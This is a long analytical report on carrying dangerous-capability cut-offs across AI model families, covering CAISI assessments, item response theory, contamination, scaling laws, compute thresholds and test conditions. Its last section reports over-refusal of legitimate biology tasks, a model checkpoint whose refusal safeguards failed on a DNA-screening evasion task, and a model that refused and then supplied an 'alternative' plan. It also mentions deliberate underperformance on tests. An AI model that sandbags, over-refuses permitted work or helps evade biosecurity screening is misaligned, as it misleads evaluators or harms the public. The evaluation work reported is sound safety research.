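DeepSeek's own results suggested a much smaller lag. On the benchmarks the company reported, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks rather than choosing them by their results, and two of them were held-out tests. V4 Pro scored 16 points below Opus 4.6 on PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting command-line programs in another programming language. It scored 17 points below Opus 4.6 on the semi-private set of abstract puzzles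 in ARC-AGI-2, which only a few outside parties may have seen. V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, although CAISI's equation implies that Opus 4.6 is more likely to succeed at every task.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July, a month after the Beijing company Z.ai released the open-weight model. CAISI fitted one scale to 15 benchmarks and 35 models and a separate scale to cyber benchmarks alone. It did not give a lag in months, but it found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall capability and to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cyber capability. Those release dates imply a lag of about six months in overall capability and four months in cyber capability.

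The July report also has results for five models on two software engineering tests, one public and one not.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (not public) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 43.8% |

The two Chinese models are 6 to 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and 34 to 36 points behind on PortBench. Their developers may have trained on the public test, but these scores alone can't separate memorised answers from real differences in skill. The tests call for different skills, since SWE-Bench Verified consists of fixing reported problems in existing software. The pattern is also not confined to Chinese or open-weight models, as Opus 4.8 is 6 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified and 17 behind on PortBench.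 Large gaps can appear on public tests too, and V4 Pro was 14 points behind Opus 4.6 on a public capture-the-flag benchmark (a set of hacking puzzles).

CAISI keeps PortBench private so that developers cannot train on it, either deliberately or by accident when they collect text from the internet. But this also prevents outsiders from checking the tasks for mistakes or for features that happen to favor some developers' models. This is a serious objection because CAISI is a US government body comparing US and Chinese models, and the Chinese models do particularly badly on the test. CAISI said in May that it planned to publish an in-depth description of PortBench. It could go further by letting independent reviewers from several countries inspect the tasks in confidence, or by publishing old tasks as it replaces them.

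### Why a shared cut-off needs equal slopes and intercepts

A test has measurement invariance if equal ability gives the same distribution of scores in every group. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use a formal definition from the psychometrician William Meredith. With score S, capability C and family F as before, it is

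P(S | C, F) = P(S | C) for every family.

Statisticians usually check the requirement in parts. In the ECI's equation, the log odds of the expected score are a × C − a × D, a straight line with slope a and intercept −a × D. If the slopes are equal across families, the test has metric invariance, and an extra unit of capability raises the log odds by the same amount in each family. An evaluator can then compare how much two developers' models have improved. If the intercepts are equal too, the test has strong invariance, and the evaluator can also compare the models' levels. Meredith's definition also requires equal random error, because a noisier test gives a wider spread of scores at the same ability.

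Test 2 from the example above shows what happens to a cut-off when these conditions fail. The figures are again invented. For developer A's models, the test's slope is 2 and its difficulty is 1. Suppose that danger begins at a capability of 1.25, so A sets the cut-off at 62%.

| Test 2 for developer B's models | Score of a B model with capability 1.25 | Capability of a B model that scores 62% |
|---|---|---|
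| Slope 2, difficulty 1 (same as A) | 62% | 1.25 |
| Slope 2, difficulty 0.5 | 82% | 0.75 |
| Slope 2, difficulty 1.5 | 38% | 1.75 |
| Slope 1, difficulty 1 | 56% | 1.50 |

When the slopes are equal and the test is easier for B, B adds safeguards earlier than it needs to. If the test is harder for B, which could result from refusals or weak elicitation, the cut-off is dangerous because B's models would have ordinary safeguards from 1.25 to 1.75. In the last row, the curves for the two families cross at a score of 50%, so a cut-off there would happen to work for both, but the 62% cut-off would not.

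Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers cannot assume invariance between language models. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so fine-tuning a model on law would raise its average score without making it more capable in general. Developers fine-tune their models on different data and to different degrees.

### Finding questions that favour one family

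A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) when it is easier for one group than for another of equal ability. To test for DIF, an evaluator needs anchor items, questions that work the same way for both groups and so put the groups on a common scale.

The evaluator first fits the equation to each family separately, which gives every question one difficulty for family A and another for family B. These difficulties are not yet comparable, because each fit sets zero at the average ability of its own models. The average difference among the anchor items estimates the offset between the two scales. Subtracting it from the difference for question j gives the shift that ability does not explain:

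Δ_j = (D_jB − D_jA) − average of (D_kB − D_kA) over the anchor items k.

Suppose three anchor items have difficulties 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 higher in B's fit than in A's. The offset is 0.5, so B's models are on average half a unit less able. Another question has a difficulty of 1.0 for A and 0.2 for B, so its shift is −0.8 − 0.5 = −1.3. When a model from A has a 50% chance of answering this question correctly, an equally able model from B has a 79% chance. The evaluator then checks whether the shift is larger than estimation error would explain. If an anchor item turns out to have DIF, the evaluator drops it and starts again, a step called purification.

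Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) used this procedure in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* to find questions that changed in difficulty when translated from English. Their anchors were the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. With about 100 models, they found significant DIF in an average of 48% of the questions they tested on a mathematics benchmark and 32% on a general knowledge benchmark. They compared languages, using the same models in each, so these percentages do not carry over to model families. The results do show that an apparently equivalent test can contain many questions that differ in difficulty between groups.

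Logistic regression can test slopes and intercepts together. For one question, with F equal to 0 for family A and 1 for family B, the evaluator fits

logit P(correct) = β0 + β1 × C + β2 × F + β3 × C × F.

If β3 is not 0, the slopes differ between the families. If β3 is 0 but β2 is not, only the intercepts differ.

Slopes are harder to estimate than difficulties and appear less stable. In the mathematics benchmark, Dhar and colleagues measured how closely the ranking of questions matched across languages, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for slope. This gives some support to CAISI's decision to leave slopes out, although leaving them out fits the data worse. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, which test things like refusing harmful requests and answering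 truthfully. Slopes varied about tenfold between questions within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected equal slopes on all eight.

Both tests for DIF require the two families to overlap in ability. Xiao and Cheng (2026) lacked this overlap in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* when they first tried to compare models that could have seen a benchmark in training with models too old to have done so. The older models were few and weak, with almost no equally able models in the other group, and on one mathematics benchmark the estimated effect changed from positive to negative when they weighted the questions differently. A similar problem arises when a new family is stronger than every earlier one. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) notes that anchor items locate a model poorly if its ability is outside the range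 of the models used for calibration, because too few of the items are of suitable difficulty.

Question selection can also introduce DIF. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual language benchmark, used models from five developers to help choose its grammar questions, then checked whether leaving out a developer's model during selection would have changed how that developer's other models scored. The differences were −0.014 for OpenAI and +0.022 for Google, smaller than the sampling noise of 0.03 to 0.04. This is reassuring for benchmarks with a varied panel, but less so for CoBench, where a single Anthropic model determined which tasks to leave out.

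No amount of data can reveal a bias that all the anchor items share. If B's developer trained on material that resembles every question, all the questions become easier for B together, and the procedure counts this as greater ability. The anchors therefore need independent justification. The best candidates are tasks written after both models had finished training and kept private.

### Contamination and tuning to public benchmarks

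Contamination means that test questions, or close copies, are in a model's training data. It causes differential item functioning (DIF) because a question becomes easier for the models that have memorised it. Xiao and Cheng measured this by comparing each model's accuracy on original questions and on paraphrases. After adjustment for any change in difficulty, a model that has the skill should do about equally well on both, while a model that has memorised the originals should do better on those.

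The researchers checked the method on models that others had deliberately contaminated. Training on the test questions raised accuracy on the originals by an average of 19 percentage points relative to the paraphrases. Models trained only on legitimate practice material showed no such advantage. Among 47 public models, rankings on the original and paraphrased questions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Only three of 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed clear signs that one model had benefited more than its peers. The largest effect was 16 percentage points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on a set of school mathematics problems.

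A stable ranking is enough for a leaderboard but not for a cut-off. Suppose memorisation adds 10 points to every score in family A, whose developer sets a cut-off at 70%. A model from an uncontaminated family with the same ability as a family A model at the cut-off would score 60% and fall below it. Comparing a new model with a contaminated reference model has the same flaw. Xiao and Cheng's method also cannot detect contamination that affects all models equally. The public models they use are several generations old, and they warn that reinforcement learning can hide memorisation in newer reasoning models.

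Contamination can also change slopes. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed multiple-choice questions, found that contaminated questions were easier and separated strong models from weak ones less well. Subtracting a fixed number of points from a contaminated family's scores would therefore not fully correct them.

Developers can also tune a model to a type of test without using the test's actual questions. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the ECI understates the gap between open-weight and proprietary models. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, Mowshowitz observed that GLM-5.2 did worse the harder a benchmark was to target. He suspects that Z.ai relied heavily on distillation, meaning that it trained GLM-5.2 on the outputs of another model, Claude Opus. He thinks distilled models do better on benchmarks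 and common tasks than on unusual tasks. If he is right, a distilled model family would be less capable at unusual tasks than the family it learned from, even at the same benchmark score.

Whether tuning biases a cut-off depends on which capability the cut-off is for. If a model is trained on thousands of hacking exercises, its score on a hacking test will overstate its general ability, but it may well pose as much cyber risk as the score suggests. Training on the answer format alone, however, raises the score without adding any useful skill.

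Even without contamination or tuning, models can favour particular answers. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 reasoning questions and found that models with similar accuracy often succeeded on different questions. Questions that the same models tended to get right often had the same correct answer, such as "Yes" or "No". A model that leans towards "Yes" will do better on questions whose answer is "Yes", whatever its reasoning ability. This grouping by answer was stronger when evaluators scored the option label (A, B, C or D) than when they scored the option text.

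### One ability or several

Using a single scale also means assuming that models differ mainly in one general ability. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Ho and colleagues found that the ECI accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results.

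Some of this agreement comes from comparing models released years apart, which vary more in capability and so raise the correlation. Safety decisions more often concern models released a few months apart, and Epoch AI warns that benchmark results may disagree more for these.

Deviations from a single scale also correlate with developer to some extent. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture the most variation between models. The first component captured about half the variation and had positive weights on the benchmarks that mattered most. The second was only borderline significant. It had positive weights on tests of agentic work, such as operating a computer, and negative weights on tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Burnham named it "Claudiness"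 because the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

A cut-off on the general scale would therefore allow more agentic ability in a Claude model than in an OpenAI model with the same score. Ho and colleagues similarly found that Claude models did better than the ECI predicted on SWE-Bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images, where Gemini models did better than predicted.

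Burnham offers two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves performance on everything, so general capability would be a reasonable guide to a dangerous skill in a new model family. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate, and scores rise together only because each developer trains its models in all of them. A developer could then train its models heavily in one dangerous skill, or hardly at all, with little effect on the general score. Burnham thinks Claudiness is only weak evidence for the contingent explanation.

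Statistical models that assign each AI model several abilities fit the data better than those that assign one, but they need more data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single factor explained 47% of the variation between models on their eight safety benchmarks, while three explained 77%. A four-skill extension of the ECI also predicted missing scores much better than the single index. However, only about 6% of the possible scores existed, and repeated fits produced different sets of skills. The fits became consistent only after the researchers added assumptions, including that new releases in a product line usually improve on earlier ones. That assumption would be risky for setting a cut-off on a new model, because the model's estimated ability would partly reflect what its developer's earlier models could do.

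A more practical option is to build a separate scale for each dangerous domain, as CAISI did for cyber capability. Epoch AI also has a Cyber ECI, which includes cyber benchmarks that its general index leaves out. To be placed on a domain's scale, a model needs scores between 5% and 95% on at least two of that domain's benchmarks, because scores near either extreme are weak evidence of ability. With so few benchmarks, contamination in one can greatly change a model's position.

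## How architecture, training data and compute change what a predictor means

Item response theory needs a model's test scores, but developers and regulators often want a forecast before anyone has tested the model or even trained it. The usual predictors for such forecasts are training compute (the number of arithmetic operations the training takes) and loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text).

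A scaling law is an equation that forecasts performance from inputs like these. The compute figure is itself usually an estimate,

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Nothing in the formula describes the quality of the text or the design of the model.

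### Families turn compute into capability at different rates

Researchers used to fit most scaling laws to one family at a time, often with only three to five models, because families differ so much in how efficiently they use compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead pooled 77 public models from 21 families. All were base models, which have been through pretraining (the long first stage of learning to predict text) but no later fine-tuning. The method uses two equations:

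S = θ_f × log C + ν_f

logit(E) = β × S + α

S is a short list of capabilities estimated from ordinary benchmarks, and E is the error rate on a harder task. The subscript f marks the numbers that vary by model family and appears only in the first equation. Two models with the same capabilities should therefore do equally well on the harder task, even if they come from different families and one used ten times as much compute.

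Three capabilities accounted for about 97% of the variation in benchmark scores, and the first alone for nearly 80%. Within each family, the first capability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9), although a straight line easily fits three or four points. In a harder test, the second equation was fitted only on models weaker than GPT-3.5 and accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent.

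If this holds for dangerous tasks too, a cut-off based on measured capabilities could carry over between families where a cut-off based on compute would not. But the benchmarks would have to cover the skills the dangerous task needs, and the ones used here tested general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming.

### Sloth: one slope for every family

With a separate slope and intercept for each family, nobody can make a forecast from compute until at least two of its models exist. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, removed this obstacle by assuming that all families share the same slopes. For family i and skill k,

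skill_ik = α_ik + β_k1 × log N + β_k2 × log D + β_k3 × log N × log D.

Only the intercept α_ik is specific to the model family. It accounts for everything that parameter and token counts don't measure, such as data quality and fine-tuning. A second equation turns a weighted sum of the skills into an expected score on each benchmark.

An evaluator can then estimate a new family's intercepts by testing just one of its models, such as the smallest. The slopes and benchmark weights are already known from other families, so the evaluator can work out the model's skills from its scores and subtract the part of each skill that its size and training text explain, which leaves the intercept. With three skills, each new family has three unknown intercepts, and one model's scores on three or more suitable benchmarks can determine them.

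In an invented example, an evaluator assumes that skill = α + log10 C, where C is training compute and the slope of 1 is the same for every model family. A new family's small model, trained with 10^23 operations, has a skill of 0.5. That makes α equal to 0.5 − 23 = −22.5, so a large model trained with 10^25 operations should reach 2.5. If the danger threshold is 3, the large model looks safe. But if this family's true slope is 1.3, the large model will reach 3.1. The evaluator can't detect the error from the small model alone, because a line of any slope can pass through one point.

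Maia Polo and colleagues tested the assumption on data from 30 families and 12 benchmarks, taken from two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. They tested one family at a time, keeping only its smallest model in the training data and predicting the scores of the larger ones. They also removed closely related models, so that a base model could not help to predict its own fine-tuned version. The table gives average errors, in percentage points, for four families on the leaderboard's first version. The compute-only equation uses C alone, and the Sloth results are for three skills.

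| Family | Compute only, shared intercept | Compute only, own intercept | Sloth, shared intercept | Sloth, own intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 10.5 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| Yi-1.5 | 11.0 | 2.3 | 6.1 | 1.7 |
| Gemma | 8.0 | 9.1 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| Falcon | 9.1 | 9.1 | 6.5 | 6.8 |

For Llama 3 and Yi-1.5, using one small model from the family removed most of the error in the compute-only forecast. This did not help for Gemma or Falcon, possibly because their slopes differ from the shared ones or their smallest models are unusual. For Code Llama, a family specialised in programming, the error under Sloth fell from 14.4 points with the shared intercept to 5.3 with the family's own. A developer who borrows a forecast in this way can expect it to work for many families but cannot tell beforehand whether it will work for its own.

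### Adding uncertainty, and a disagreement about data

Sloth gives a single predicted score with no indication of how wrong it might be. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, kept the shared slopes but treated the family intercepts as random draws from a normal distribution. This lets them calculate standard errors for the slopes and a 95% prediction interval for an untested model. They used 285 models from 170 families, counting each fine-tuned version as a separate family from its base model.

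Nearly all the intervals for larger models, predicted from smaller models in the same family, contained the actual scores. The intervals were widest for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning. Most of the width came from scatter in individual scores rather than uncertainty about the equation, so data on more families would not narrow the intervals much. Cai and colleagues leave family-specific slopes to future work, so the intervals do not account for the kind of error in the invented example above.

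The framework also shows why equal compute need not produce equal skills even when two families have the same intercepts. A developer can spend a budget on a bigger model or on more text. At 10^24 operations, the best choice for mathematics was 11 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. For common-sense reasoning it was 180 billion parameters and just under 1 trillion tokens. (Both answers lie at limits that Cai and colleagues set to avoid extrapolating beyond their data.)

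However, these allocations are far from settled. In Sloth, the mathematics benchmarks belong mainly to a "reasoning" skill that depends on model size and hardly at all on the amount of training text. At about 2 × 10^23 operations, Sloth recommends 72 billion parameters and 0.45 trillion tokens for that skill. At a slightly larger budget, the later framework recommends 2.8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens for mathematics. The two studies differ this much even though they share several researchers and much of their data. Forecasts of total scores can evidently be good even when it is uncertain where a skill comes from, but a forecast for a family with an unusual balance of size and data depends on how the skill is explained.

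### Equal loss, different abilities

Loss should be a better predictor than compute, because it reflects how well the training actually went. For a comparison across families, the question is whether models with the same loss on general text also have the same loss on test questions. Within one training recipe, the two losses follow a curve:

L_test ≈ K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test.

L_text is the loss on general text and L_test is the loss on the correct answers to a benchmark. E_text and E_test are the lowest values of these losses that the recipe could reach, and K and κ set the shape of the curve. As training continues, a model moves down its curve. If two families share a curve, a cut-off on loss means the same thing for both.

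Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, looked for what moves a model onto a different curve. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and compared models that differed in one respect at a time. They varied:

- the pretraining data
- the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens
- the architecture
- the model's size and the length of text it can handle at once
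- settings of the training algorithm, such as the learning rate

Changing the data moved the curve by far the most, while the tokenizer and architecture had small effects and the other changes had almost none. The architectures were quite different. Llama is a transformer, the standard design, in which each token draws directly on earlier ones, while Mamba is a state-space model that carries a running summary of the text forward. The table shows the loss (lower is better) of models with about 420 million parameters after training on roughly 8 billion tokens.

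| Pretraining data | Architecture | Loss on general text | Loss on five tests | Loss on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, have the same loss on general text as those trained on C4, a more general web collection, but their losses on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, are far apart. Yet the C4 model does slightly better on two of the five tests, one on completing everyday scenes and the other on reasoning about physical objects. The Pile models have the lowest loss on general text, partly because one of the five text collections in that average comes from The Pile, but they do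 worse on the tests than the FineWeb-Edu models. A cut-off based on loss on general text would have ranked these families in the wrong order.

The same could happen with a dangerous skill. If one developer's training data included much more virology than another's, their models might differ greatly in what they could tell a user about viruses, even with equal loss. The difference would barely affect the average loss, because virology is a tiny fraction of general text.

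The architecture result is reassuring only for predictors based on loss, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared what models can do at a given loss, not how much compute they need to reach it. If a new architecture reached the same loss with a tenth of the compute, a loss cut-off would still hold, but a compute cut-off would be ten times too high.

The evidence is also limited to conventional pretraining. The researchers trained only small models themselves, added some public ones, and used ordinary benchmarks. They cite other work in which the relationship between loss and accuracy was quite different for a model that gained layers during training. None of the experiments involved reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, or distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, although developers now use both heavily.

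### What post-training changes

Post-training, which covers everything a developer does to a model after pretraining, can transform a model without changing its pretraining compute or loss. *Beyond Compression* (2026) followed Qwen3-4B, a small model, through distillation on mathematics problems. The base model solved 10.5% of the problems on a single attempt, and the finished model solved 68.4%. With 224 attempts per problem, the base model solved 68% at least once and the finished model solved 94%. Much, but not all, of the gain on single attempts therefore came from making the model reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally.

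A rule that counted only the operations spent on the distilled model would also miss what its developer gained from the teacher's training. Distillation can change the balance of skills too, as *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) reports. The paper also reports that a stronger base model does not always become a stronger finished model.

Within a single recipe, pretraining still seems to be a useful guide to performance after further training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained small models on records of human games and tested them on puzzles. Among models of the same size, those with better pretraining stayed ahead after fine-tuning on worked solutions. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that Shen and colleagues found that pretraining loss predicts performance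 after a fixed amount of reinforcement learning. But the rate of early improvement varied with the pretraining data, so the model family still matters.

The broadest evidence comes from Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They gathered scores for about 7,000 models, most of them post-trained, and asked how high scores go at each level of pretraining compute. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve meant to lie above 98% of the models:

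ceiling = y0 + L × logistic(a + b × log10 C).

At 10^24 operations, the ceiling was 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems and 42% on GPQA. Base models were close to the ceiling on knowledge tests but well below it on mathematics and instruction following, where post-training adds more.

Zhang and colleagues then checked whether a ceiling fitted in one period still held in the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models under the ceiling stayed within two percentage points of 98%. Most of the periods were only three months long, so this result alone would be weak evidence for a rule meant to last for years. The researchers also tested 2,400 further models released up to March 2026, and the old ceilings still held for the best of them, with exceptions mainly in mathematics.

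Between the earliest and latest models in the data, the estimated mathematics ceiling for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94%, and the ceiling on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose from 15% to 52%. Some of this probably reflects longer training, since later models of a given size tend to be trained on more text. Even so, compute looks like a more stable predictor for dangers that depend on broad knowledge than for those that depend on skills like mathematics. Finding and exploiting software flaws may well depend on such skills, because developers can reward a model automatically when its code works.

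### Compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act is supposed to regulate such models according to their capabilities (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025), so it uses compute to predict risk. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

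How much capability 10^25 operations buys depends on who spends them and when. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted this equation to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025:

logit(MMLU-Pro score) = β0 + β × log10 C + period + developer + model.

Each of the last three terms can be restated as a multiple of compute. If a developer's term is ν, its models score as though they had been trained with 10^(ν/β) times as much compute as models from small developers, the reference group. Microsoft's term is 1.41 and β is 0.79, so its multiple is about 61. DeepSeek's multiple is 2.3. On these figures, a Microsoft model trained with 4 × 10^23 operations should match a DeepSeek model trained with 10^25, although only the DeepSeek model would reach the EU's threshold.

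These multiples are hard to apply to other models. Microsoft's advantage over DeepSeek is about 26-fold across all the models, but the study's coefficients imply an advantage of only about 1.3-fold among the larger models of major developers. A regulator that corrected for each developer's efficiency using its small models could therefore be badly wrong about its large ones. A developer's average is also a poor guide to a particular model. After adjustment for release period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as compute-efficient as one from the same developer at the 10th percentile. For hard mathematics, the ratio was 186.

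The score that a given amount of training compute produces also changes over time. On MMLU-Pro, shared technical progress made compute 7.5 times as effective between early 2023 and late 2024, so a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have had to fall to 1.3 × 10^24 to keep corresponding to the same score. In mathematics, the gain was 11-fold, and the threshold would have had to fall to 9 × 10^23. The study leaves out reasoning models, which use additional compute while answering, and relies on outside estimates of the training compute of many large proprietary models.

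Mertens and colleagues nevertheless attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. This is compatible with large differences between developers, because the best model at the end of the period had used about 5,000 times as much compute as the best at the start. Over that range, compute is bound to separate strong models from weak ones. But a threshold has to separate models near a single value, where a tenfold difference in efficiency matters much more.

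The best argument for compute thresholds is that they are an easy first filter. A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will take before training starts, but can run capability tests only once there is a model to test. Refusals, weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance can lower capability test scores, but they don't change the compute figure. Developers also don't have to decide in advance which dangers to test for. Because the filter is only used to choose which models need closer testing, many false alarms are acceptable. It doesn't have to predict risk accurately, as long as it misses very few dangerous models.

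By that standard, the average capability at 10^25 operations matters less than the highest capability anyone can achieve with fewer operations. Zhang and colleagues' ceilings are therefore better than an average trend for setting a filter, though by design about 2% of models exceed them. The ceilings also cover ordinary benchmarks and mostly open-weight models, and a new kind of training could raise them without warning.

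A compute threshold is most likely to miss small, efficient models and distilled ones. The AI Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below 10^25 operations. Regulators could check whether the threshold is still in the right place by running dangerous capability evaluations each year on a few of the strongest models below it, including some distilled from models above it.

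## How test conditions differ between developers

Two equally capable models can get different scores if their developers test them differently. One developer might switch off the safety filters, supply good tools and let the model work for hours, while another might ask the public product each question only once.

A threshold borrowed from another developer will be unsafe if the borrower's test brings out less of a model's ability than the original test did, and too cautious if it brings out more.

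### One checkpoint under several safeguards

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much the choice of model variant can matter. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks from AI, tested several variants of the OpenAI model in October and November 2026. The variants shared one checkpoint but had different safeguards. Some safeguards are classifiers, which are separate programs that block hazardous requests, and others are refusals that the model learned in training. A "railfree" or helpful-only variant has neither.

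One test asks the model, working as an agent, to get around the screening that DNA synthesis companies apply to orders.

| Variant of GPT-6.2 Astra | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| Production safeguards (three configurations) | 100% |
| Biological classifiers off, first version | 2.1% |
| Biological classifiers off, updated version | 100% |
| Railfree | 0% |

The railfree variant scored 69.8%. An evaluator with only the public version would have seen nothing but refusals. Counting the refusals as failures would give a score of 0%, which is below any cut-off, and excluding them would leave nothing to score.

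That evaluator would also have missed a weakness in the safeguards. Earlier OpenAI checkpoints had refused every such request even with the classifiers off, but the first version of this one almost never did. It could have helped anyone who got past the classifiers or had them switched off under a trusted-access arrangement. OpenAI supplied the updated version after SecureBio reported the problem. The production configurations refused every request throughout, so the change would not have been visible from outside.

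The variant mattered much less for virology questions. Four variants scored between about 59% and 62% on the Virology Capabilities Test after SecureBio excluded refused questions. The safeguards evidently affected the model's refusals far more than its knowledge.

Refusal rates also vary widely between developers. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent the same 141 protein-design prompts to 19 models, whose refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Nearly all of the refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, so they probably came from a filter in front of the models. An evaluator who accessed the same model by another route might therefore get a different score.

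The date of a test can also affect its results. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks models' responses to a fixed set of hazardous and harmless biology prompts. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on October 29 and 56.7% a week later, because Anthropic's filters had changed. A biology test that counted refusals as errors could have shown a similar jump with no change in the model.

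If one developer sets a threshold using a helpful-only model, which is not trained to refuse harmful requests, and another applies that threshold to its public product, refusals will lower the product's score and the test will underestimate the model's dangerous capabilities. The best remedy is for both developers to test helpful-only variants.

### Correcting a score for refusals

When an evaluator cannot get a helpful-only variant, the usual correction is to score only the questions that the model answered. Let r be the share of questions it refused, A its accuracy on the rest, and R the accuracy it would have had on the refused ones. Its accuracy without refusals would be

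T = (1 − r) × A + r × R.

If a developer counts refusals as errors, dividing the model's score by the share of questions it answered gives its accuracy on those questions. This equals the accuracy it would have had if it had answered every question only if it would have done equally well on the ones it refused.

In a hypothetical test with 50 easy and 50 hard questions, a model that refused none would get 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right, for a score of 70%. But the model refuses 20 of the 100 questions.

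| Questions refused | Correct answers | Refusals counted as errors | Divided by 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 easy, 10 hard | 36 + 20 | 56% | 70% |
| 20 hard | 45 + 15 | 60% | 75% |
| 20 easy | 27 + 25 | 52% | 65% |

With a cut-off of 68%, the uncorrected score would wrongly clear the model in every row, and the corrected score would still clear it in the last row.

Models refuse some kinds of task more than others. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 61 legitimate research tasks, many containing alarming words, and 46 tasks that hid a hazard in attached data. Most models refused the legitimate tasks more often, which suggests that they or their filters were reacting to the wording. GPT-5.5's provider filter blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks, and the model itself declined only another 4%. On a dangerous capability test, the questions with the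 most alarming words may well be the ones closest to the threat, so a score based only on the questions a model answered could leave out the most important ones.

A cautious evaluator can calculate a range for T instead. R must lie between 0 and 100%, so T lies between the uncorrected score and that score plus r. In the first row of the example, the range is 56% to 76%, and the developer would compare 76% with the cut-off. The range is narrow enough to be useful only when the model refuses few questions. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% when SecureBio tested it in April 2026 on questions about especially dangerous human pathogens. Claude Opus 4 did better on the questions it answered, but it refused over 90% of the test questions, so its range would be more than 90 points wide.

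Although item response theory can adjust for the difficulty of the questions a model answered, it cannot measure a model's capability on a topic if the model refuses every question about it.

A model may also give useful help after refusing. GPT-5.5 began every run of one protein-design planning task with a refusal, then often researched an "alternative" plan that met many of the criteria for the original plan. Discarding such runs understates the model's ability. Evaluators should report refusals, partial answers and full answers separately, and say whether each refusal came from the filter or the model.

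### Tools and scaffolding

A scaffold, or harness, is the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, returning their results and ending the run. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold.

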